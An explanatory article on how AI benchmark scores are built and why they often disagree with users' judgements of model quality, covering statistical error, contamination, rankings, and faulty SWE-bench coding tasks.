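# Benchmark scores and user judgement as measures of AI model quality

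## What are benchmark scores and user judgements, and why do they conflict?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these models are now large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code, translate and summarise. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. User judgement is a person's overall view of how good a model is, based on using it or comparing its outputs with another model's.

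Benchmark scores and user judgements often disagree. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 people about how they evaluate models, in which 86% said they had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media, nearly all technical, and the question asked only whether this had ever happened. The survey shows that the experience is familiar to heavy users, but not how often scores mislead or whether the score or the user was wrong.

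### How a benchmark turns tasks into a number

Engineers at Mechanize, a company that builds training and test tasks for AI, describe a benchmark task as having three parts: a prompt that states the work, an environment in which the model does it, and a grader that marks the result. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks. The evaluator puts each question and its four possible answers into a template and sends it to the model. A short program then finds the chosen letter in the reply and checks it against the key, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Other benchmarks need a more complex setup, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains. In coding benchmarks, the grader usually runs a suite of tests on the program the model has written. When answers are free text, the grader may be a second language model, known as a model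 judge, and the choice of judge can change the score.

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits that an evaluator uses to run a model on a benchmark. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a now-retired coding benchmark that was once standard, by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Limits on time and computing also affect scores. If a model's score is still rising as its budget grows, OpenAI advises evaluators to report it as performance under that harness and budget, not as the most the model can do.

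The last step is to average the results, which requires someone to choose weights. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a Decision Index that combines six tests. In November 2026 it cut the weight of NVIDIA's When2Call from 25% to 10%, so a ten-point gain on that test now adds one point to the index instead of two and a half. The top three models are within one point of each other, so a change in weights could reorder them. An average can also hide the weakness that matters most to a particular reader. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields and put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, but called it bad at software engineering.

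Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. When Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and settings, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and scores varied about as much when nothing in the set-up changed. This much variation is expected because the test has 198 questions, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about three points (the square root of 0.77 × 0.23 / 198). Two models whose scores are a few points apart may therefore be equally good.

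Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A set of short Python puzzles may give a model the same score every time and still reveal little about whether it can maintain a large program. A capability such as "mathematical reasoning" cannot be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends two indirect checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same capability should agree with each other, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that capability from others.

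Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, and it can happen by accident. If a developer's copy of the web includes a page with the GPQA-Diamond questions and answers, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. A school whose funding depends on exam results will drill its pupils in past papers, and its results will rise faster than its pupils' knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described how this works for language models in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers now train models on such tasks, with a reward for each correct answer. A team can build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without copying any of its questions, and the score will go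 up while the model improves little elsewhere. Karpathy gave this as his reason for losing trust in benchmarks. How much it raises any given score is harder to establish.

### How people judge models

The most common form of user judgement is an impression formed over days or weeks of work. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes using two new coding models side by side for several days. He thought OpenAI's Codex 5.3 was slightly better at finding bugs, but it needed more detailed instructions for mundane jobs and sometimes skipped files. He would recommend Anthropic's Claude to anyone with little experience of software. He was partly judging Claude Code, the program through which he used Claude. Users also work with a model through a harness of this kind, and it is seldom the one used to produce the published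 score.

A "vibe check" is a quicker test in which the user tries a new model on a few of their own prompts. Itzhak and colleagues found that 82% of the people they surveyed had done this. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their own way of working. Such checks can be fairly systematic. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, 12 of whom began with vibe checks. One of them, who was designing a creative-writing assistant, ran the same prompt for different characters, judged whether the lines sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet.

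In a blind comparison, a person sees two answers to the same request without knowing which model wrote which, and picks one, which is called a pairwise preference. Chatbot Arena, which Willison (2025) describes as the usual place for this kind of evaluation, combines many visitors' choices into a leaderboard. Hiding the models' names stops a brand's reputation from influencing the choice, but it also limits the judgement to what the person can notice in the answers.

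In expert review, someone who knows the field checks the output. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 15 of whom relied on expert review, such as having lawyers check legal accuracy. One practitioner who worked on legal research had found thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of little use, because legal research answers can fail in very specific ways that the buttons don't identify. Experts and users can also want different things. Another interviewee recalled sessions in which a system did something only roughly related to the request, and the user was delighted even though the engineers considered it a bug.

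These differences alone can produce conflict, even when nobody has gamed either measure. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote problems from two coding benchmarks to suit four imagined users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. Model judges then chose between two models' answers from each user's point of view. When GPT-5.1 was compared with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner, one model's win rate was 3% on the original problems, 6% after a neutral rewording and 77% on the personalised versions. The judges were language models simulating users, so real beginners might choose differently. But the experiment shows that a comparison can reverse when the request and the standard of judgement change together.

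### How benchmarks gained their authority

Benchmarks date from the late 1950s, but much of their authority comes from speech recognition research in the 1980s. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reports that US agencies had grown wary of funding AI research because its results so often fell short of what researchers had promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, responded in 1986 by proposing that the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared sets of recordings and that he grade projects by their results on them. One of these sets, TIMIT, held 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers and already had separate parts for training and testing. Sponsors could now follow progress on a chart. Researchers at first objected to being tested twice a year, but they were soon running the tests themselves every hour.

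Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a less favourable account of the early tests. It reports that the leading AI systems failed to beat plain statistical methods on a 1987 DARPA benchmark, and that this helped cause a long decline in AI funding. The two accounts can both be true if the tests rescued speech recognition but damaged the reputation of the wider field, and in both, funders had begun to act on the results of a shared test.

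ImageNet, a benchmark made of labelled photographs, helped turn AI research towards the "deep learning" methods on which today's models rest. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers beat every other program in the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. ImageNet had this influence even though its choice of categories was odd. More than 100 of the 1,000 were breeds of dog, and Barocas and colleagues find the reasons for the selection not entirely clear. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, by which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best existing score.

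With language models, benchmark scores moved from research papers into marketing. Chief executives have quoted their models' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. People now get launch claims, leaderboard rankings and word of mouth all at once, often before they have used a model. On the day Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison passed on Anthropic's description of the model, its first place on a leaderboard and the positive "buzz", but he had not yet tried it (Willison, 2026). Tests also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in its current general index and fourteen as "legacy", including GPQA-Diamond.

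### Three positions on what the evidence is worth

Some hold that scores are the only reproducible evidence. The engineer Haldar comes close to this view in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, where he calls benchmarks "perhaps the only signal" of raw capability, although he thinks scores translate less directly into practical performance for language models than they did for computer chips. The best argument for the position comes from an experiment that Barocas and colleagues recount. Four researchers, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, built new test sets for ImageNet and for a smaller image benchmark, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new sets, by a margin equal to about five years of progress. If careful copying shifts results that much, researchers who each gathered their own test could not compare their findings,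 and users' private impressions would be even harder to compare. The argument establishes the need for a common test, but not that any particular one measures what buyers care about.

Others hold that developers game the scores and that only use reveals quality. Lambert barely looked at the benchmark results for the two coding models he compared. Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, calls such tests "mostly marketing tools". He argues that a company will not release a model until it can point to some test that the model wins, so good scores do not help distinguish one release from another. Goedecke also distrusts quick impressions. The mood at GPT-5's launch was very negative, but three months later a version of it had become his preferred model for coding. He concludes that users have to give a model real work and follow that work closely enough to check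 the answers, which takes time. Both writers are experienced programmers reporting on their own practice, and neither has an outside standard to show that the user's verdict was right.

The third view is that scores and judgements are partial measures of different things. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) object to treating a finite, specific set of tasks as a measure of general ability, though they do not deny that benchmarks are useful. They compare this to a museum that claims to exhibit everything in the world. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Brodsky in *Beyond the leaderboard* that evaluators should study the model and its user as a pair, since problems tend to appear over several turns of conversation. This view seems the most defensible of the three, but it gives no rule for what to do when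 the measures disagree.

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt lists the criticisms of benchmarks, including gaming, narrow goals and poor transfer to the real world, and accepts them all. But he also points out that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on benchmarks. He explains this by distinguishing scores from rankings. Accuracy figures do not carry over between datasets, but the order of the models largely does. Models that did better on CIFAR-10 generally did better on ImageNet. Researchers also assembled ImageNot, a set of noisy web images as unlike ImageNet as they could make it, and when they trained the main models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

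That evidence comes from image classification, and there are exceptions even there. In the 1990s, a rival method, the support vector machine, was competitive with neural networks at recognising handwritten digits, which was one reason researchers lost interest in neural networks. Newer benchmarks such as ImageNet later showed that neural networks were clearly better. Hardt doubts that the old stability extends to language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher just because it was better prepared for the test. He would correct for this by training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Rankings that combine many tasks are also fragile, and adding weak models can change the order at the top. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, evaluators turn to using models as judges, which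 favour their own output.

### Better than another model, or good enough for the work?

Hardt's distinction between rankings and scores matters to anyone choosing a model, because showing that one model is better than another takes different evidence from showing that a model is good enough for a person's work. To compare two models, an evaluator needs to test both on the same tasks under comparable conditions, with enough tasks to tell a real difference from chance. The tasks don't have to match any one person's work exactly, as long as the models would rank in the same order on that work. Either a benchmark or a well-run blind comparison can provide this evidence.

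Whether a model is good enough depends on how many mistakes the task can tolerate. The best model available may still make too many for one use, while a much weaker model may be enough for another. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, doubts that a model needs to solve open problems in mathematics to provide a taco recipe, and he suspects that many tasks need far smaller models than the current leaders. To judge whether a model is adequate, users need to know its error rate on their own material, with their own tools, and have some idea of how serious an error would be. Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute because they change even between nearly identical test sets.

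Several of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model, but none ran a general suite such as MMLU to evaluate the finished product. For that they relied on users, experts and their own tests. One of them builds a system that writes up conversations between doctors and patients, where a single wrong word can ruin an entire clinical report. He needs to know how often that happens, and he can't learn that from a model's rank.

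## What must be true for a score to measure quality?

When a developer reports that its model scored 80% on a coding benchmark, readers tend to conclude that the model is good at coding. That conclusion rests on a chain of five assumptions:

- The tasks represent the work people mean by "coding".
- The grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.
- The model did not see the answers in training.
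- The model's lead over its rivals is larger than chance would produce.
- The result carries over to other settings, such as another company's code or another harness.

A benchmark can meet four of these conditions and still mislead, and the resulting error can raise or lower the score. Contamination raises it, as does a coding test suite with gaps, because broken programs pass. A coding test that requires one particular function name lowers the score by failing working programs. A reader who distrusts an 80% score therefore can't assume that the true figure is lower.

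### How carefully do benchmark designers check?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that were off topic, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts chose the final 445 and recorded what each paper claimed its benchmark measured, where the tasks came from, how answers were scored and what evidence the paper gave.

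Only about four in ten of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of the ability they were testing. About 78% gave a definition, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term (such as "harmlessness") has several possible meanings or no clear one. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to say whether the tasks represent the ability.

Benchmark developers often chose tasks for convenience. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them from such datasets. Bean and colleagues give AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, as an example of the risk. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

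Most benchmarks (81.3%) scored at least some answers by exact match, which is easy to run and repeatable but can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Some (21.1%) asked for answers in a structured format such as JSON, where a model can lose marks for its formatting alone. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

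These figures describe only what was written in the papers, so a benchmark may still be good even if its paper doesn't justify it. In a summary for the public, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) state that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters", but they did not test this claim in the review. Most papers had a single main reviewer. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages that depend on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are rough. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers advertise.

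The paper ends with eight recommendations and applies them to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. It concludes that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics and less clearly so for "logical reasoning".

| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear definition, but no separate measure of reading comprehension and logic |
| Measure that ability and nothing else | Arithmetic slips can cost marks; the authors gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark |
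| Choose representative tasks | Problem writers worked from varied prompts; no reworded versions of the same problem |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Needs a private set of problems; models do noticeably worse on new, similar ones |
| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
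| Justify the benchmark's validity | Comparison with earlier mathematics sets, but no account of how the problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

### How big a difference could be chance?

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks its authors could have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from this idea and applies the standard statistics of sampling. If a model answers a share p of n tasks correctly, the standard error of its score is

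√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 3.5 points either way. Another 500 tasks of the same kind could easily have produced a score of 77% or 83%.

A comparison of two models has to allow for the error in both scores. Suppose an older model scores 74.9% on the 500 tasks and a newer one scores 80.9%. Their standard errors are 1.94 and 1.76 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.94² + 1.76²) = 2.6 points, and the 95% margin is about 5 points. The six-point rise is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the true gain could be from 1 to 11 points. A four-point rise would not be significant.

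That calculation treats the models as if they had been tested on separate random sets of tasks, but both were tested on the same 500. If the set contains many easy tasks, both scores go up, and most of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference between the models on each task and calculating the standard error from those differences.

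A rise of six points on 500 tasks is a net gain of 30 tasks. If the two models' successes were unrelated, their results would differ on about 173 tasks, and the 95% margin would be 5.1 points. But models usually fail many of the same tasks, so suppose the newer one solves 50 tasks that the older one failed and fails 20 that the older one solved. The net gain is still 30, but the results differ on only 70 tasks. The standard error is then √(70 − 30²/500) / 500 = 0.0165, and the 95% margin is 3.2 points. This calculation requires the task-by-task results of both models, so a reader who has only the two published percentages must use the wider margin.

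The simple formula can also make a score look more precise than it is, because it assumes that the tasks are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Models also vary from one attempt to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open coding models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory always give the same answer, small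 differences in how the computers do the arithmetic can change the steps a model takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this range applies only to similar models, tasks and conditions, and advises evaluators to measure their own.

The formula for a single run already includes this variation. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, averaged 34.4% over ten runs in one of the harnesses. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that score, and the runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about half the variance came from luck within the runs. Averaging more runs reduces that half but not the variance from the choice of tasks. Lowering the temperature is not a remedy either, because it can change the model's behaviour. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero.

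Variation between repeated runs also helps explain why users disagree about a model. In the harness where it averaged 34.4%, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A user who can retry and keep the best result gets a success rate close to the higher figure, while one who needs the same job done correctly every time gets the lower one.

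*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for calculating error bars, notes that researchers have largely reported scores without them. Where error bars do appear, they may be too narrow. Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Even a correct error bar covers only chance, so a contaminated benchmark with 10,000 tasks would still give a wrong score, with a narrow error bar.

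### Can a ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

Hardt, whose book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* came out in October 2026, regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Models can keep the same order on a new dataset even when their scores change. For example, if a benchmark's tasks are unusually hard, or some of its listed answers are wrong, every model scores lower, but the order stays the same as long as they all lose about the same amount.

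The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests fit this explanation. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, 2019) reported that accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet and by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10. It attributed the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets, and found no sign that years of competition had tuned the models to the old ones. Gains on the original tests came with even larger gains on the new ones. However, the stable order on ImageNot was found among models with the same preparation, because Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, trained every model on the same images.

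Benchmarks often disagree about which of two language models is better. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the models as released, the average τ was 0.51, so two benchmarks typically agreed on the order of about three pairs in four. Even the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, reached only 0.56.

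The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.74, or about 87% of pairs, and agreement between the mathematics tests rose to 0.82. Unequal preparation therefore seems to have caused much of the conflict. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this. Its method needs no practice questions and also brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings much closer together. The 61 models were all fairly small, with fewer than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the tests were multiple choice, so the leading models might behave differently on long tasks.

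The equalised ranking shows which model is stronger once all have had the same practice, which helps researchers compare ways of building models. Most buyers, however, use a model as it comes. If a developer has given its model extra practice at the kind of coding a buyer needs, that practice is a real advantage, and equal training would hide it. But buyers can't tell from a ranking of released models whether extra practice helps with the work or only with the test.

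In his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt uses voting theory to explain why combined rankings are fragile. Suppose model A comes first and B second on two tasks, and B comes first and A second on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. Then two weak models are added that rank below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2, so B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt argues that combined rankings become more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied.

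The evidence for stable rankings is therefore strongest where models had the same training and were tested on a single kind of task. A leaderboard of commercial language models usually meets neither condition, and if the leaders are a point or two apart, their order may also be due to chance.

### Do many scores together reveal an underlying ability?

If one benchmark is unreliable, a large collection of them might still show what a model can do. Psychologists faced a similar problem with intelligence and personality, and developed factor analysis to deal with it. Its basic equation is x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of test scores, f is its level on a few hidden abilities, L holds the weight of each ability in each test, and e is error. Only x is known, so the analyst looks for weights and abilities that would produce the observed correlations between tests. If models that do well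 on one mathematics test also do well on another, but no better than usual on a geography quiz, the analysis will tend to find an ability that affects the two mathematics tests but not the quiz.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns of the University of Oxford, applies this method to 4,395 models and 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor and called it "Artificial General Ability".

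Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for the size of the model. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age, not because they reflect a common talent. Size statistically explained 47% of the variation in the factor. But after Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size doesn't fully explain why the scores are correlated.

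Kearns's own statistical model lets an AI model's size influence its abilities, and lets those abilities influence its scores along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor then splits into three main ones, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first is strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in puzzles that require common sense or recognising sarcasm, and the third in problems with many steps. Kearns says that including size exposed the general factor as an illusion. But when he kept the S-shaped curve and left size out, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split seems to come mostly from the curve.

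A useful theory of abilities should also predict scores on tests it has not used. Kearns held back one set of puzzles at a time, fitted his model to the lower 80% of scores on it, and predicted the top 20%. His average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main rival method, and his model did better on 12 of the 19 sets. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), so the thesis does not establish that his three abilities predict scores better.

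Other studies disagree about how many abilities there are. Zhang and colleagues found that a single component explained 69% of the variation across their 24 benchmarks, and 85% after the models were given equal preparation. This component also tracked the amount of computing used in training. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which estimates ability from 102 models' answers to individual questions, got better results with a separate scale for each benchmark than with one scale for all of them. The number of abilities found appears to depend on the models, the tests and the statistical method.

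A common factor shows that models which do well on one test in the collection tend to do well on the others, so a few tests can stand in for many. It doesn't show that a single ability causes the scores, since model size, computing power or shared training data could produce the same pattern. Combining tests also doesn't remove a fault they share. Kearns's puzzles are all multiple choice, and he describes them as contrived, so the factor may partly reflect skill at contrived multiple-choice puzzles. Raji and colleagues' objection to "general" benchmarks applies here too, because a factor drawn from 19 sets of puzzles is still a summary of those puzzles. To find out whether it predicts good work or satisfied users, researchers would have to compare it with measurements of work quality and user satisfaction.

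## Do coding scores show how useful a model's code is?

Coding is a good field for comparing test scores with the quality of real work, because programmers already judge each other's code before they use it. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a bug or ask for a change by opening an "issue", or offer new code in a "pull request". The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, merge the pull request, ask for changes or turn it down. A coding score usually shows how often a model's code passes automatic tests, but maintainers also want to know whether the code solves the right problem and whether others can work with it later.

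### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a test

SWE-bench, the most influential of these benchmarks, uses issues that programmers have already resolved. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests without and with the rest of each pull request, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

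One task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had reported that pyreverse, a pylint tool that draws diagrams of a program, ignored "type hints", the labels that tell a reader whether a value is text, a number or something else. The report included a short example and the output the user expected. A later pull request fixed the problem and added tests. An evaluator uses this history as follows:

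1. Take a copy of pylint as it was before the fix.
2. Give the model that copy and the text of the issue, but not the fix or the tests.
3. Apply the model's changes, known as a patch, to the copy.
4. Run the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to see whether the patch resolves the issue.
5. Run the tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to see whether the patch has broken anything else.

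The patch must pass every test in steps 4 and 5, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. These tasks are much closer to a programmer's job than a short puzzle is. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes 33 lines. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

Some of the tests turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a function ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the model's code must produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers agreed on in a discussion the model never sees.

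To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 (worst) for vague instructions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. OpenAI included as many tasks of over an hour as it could and chose the others at random.

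OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise came from easier tasks, but scores also improved among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the filter had removed some impossible ones. Verified still mostly tested small repairs. The reviewers thought a developer could finish 196 of the 500 tasks in under 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

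### What was wrong with the tasks that models failed?

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests explained the slow rise. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

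In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. The pylint task is one of these. The programmer who fixed pyreverse wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the issue never mentions it. If a model solves the problem with a function of a different name, the tests fail with an import error before checking any diagrams.

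In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task had not asked for. One pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI picked, which a strong model had found hard. Tests that reject correct code will be especially common among those. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a model could score at most 83.6% without cheating, so the leading models, at 80.9%, would have had almost no room left to improve.

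Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra tests for Verified, partly by inventing plausible wrong patches and looking for tests that would catch them. They then re-marked 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard. Of these, 2,184 (about one in five) failed the new tests, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

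One example from Yu and colleagues involves a database password. Python's tool for starting another program needs the password as text, but 25 patches passed it on without converting it. The original tests used only a text password, while the new test also uses a number. It is debatable whether the patches are wrong, because Yu and colleagues do not mention numeric passwords in their summary of the issue, and a strict reader could call the new test too broad. The one-in-five figure therefore depends on how much a programmer should be expected to anticipate.

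### Had the models seen the answers?

OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

The company then tested models from three developers for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each Verified task, including the human fix, and up to 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorized. One model judge graded the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from that fix word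 for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

These examples leave little doubt that all three models were trained on some of the tasks. It is less clear how much this raised their scores. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on tasks they were trained on, but it gives no figure for the effect and published only a few selected conversations.

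Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tested for contamination by checking whether the top ten systems did better on older fixes, which have had more time to spread across the web. They found almost no relation between the age of a fix and the systems' success (a correlation of −0.07, with a margin of error that includes zero). But this test could easily miss contamination, because all the tasks were public by October 2023, well before the leading systems of 2025 came out. The models in those systems could have seen the newer fixes as well as the older ones.

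*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a different comparison that did find a large gap. Riddell, Ni and Cohan divided the problems in two older coding benchmarks by how closely they resembled training data. Models' results on the most and least similar problems differed by 32 to 62.5%. Similarity to training data may not explain the whole gap, because problems that appear often on the web may also be easier.

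### SWE-Bench Pro and the broken tasks that models passed

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had designed to be harder to memorise and closer to professional work. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The 731 public tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences, chosen because their conditions on reuse might discourage AI companies from training on the code. Another 858 form a private test set, and 276 come from start-ups' private code. The human-written fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files.

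Pro's designers also tried to prevent the problem seen in the pylint task. They added a list of requirements to each description and, where it mattered, the names of the functions used in the tests. This makes the marking fairer but the tasks less like ordinary work, in which a programmer often has to find out what the person reporting a problem wants.

At first, Pro looked much harder than Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the public tasks with 43.6%. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the start-ups' tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of companies' private code, but memorised public code might explain some of it, and their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

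Scores then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the audit. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the audit could have missed some faults.

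Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that were too strict or checked for unstated requirements. Other tests checked too little, and some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

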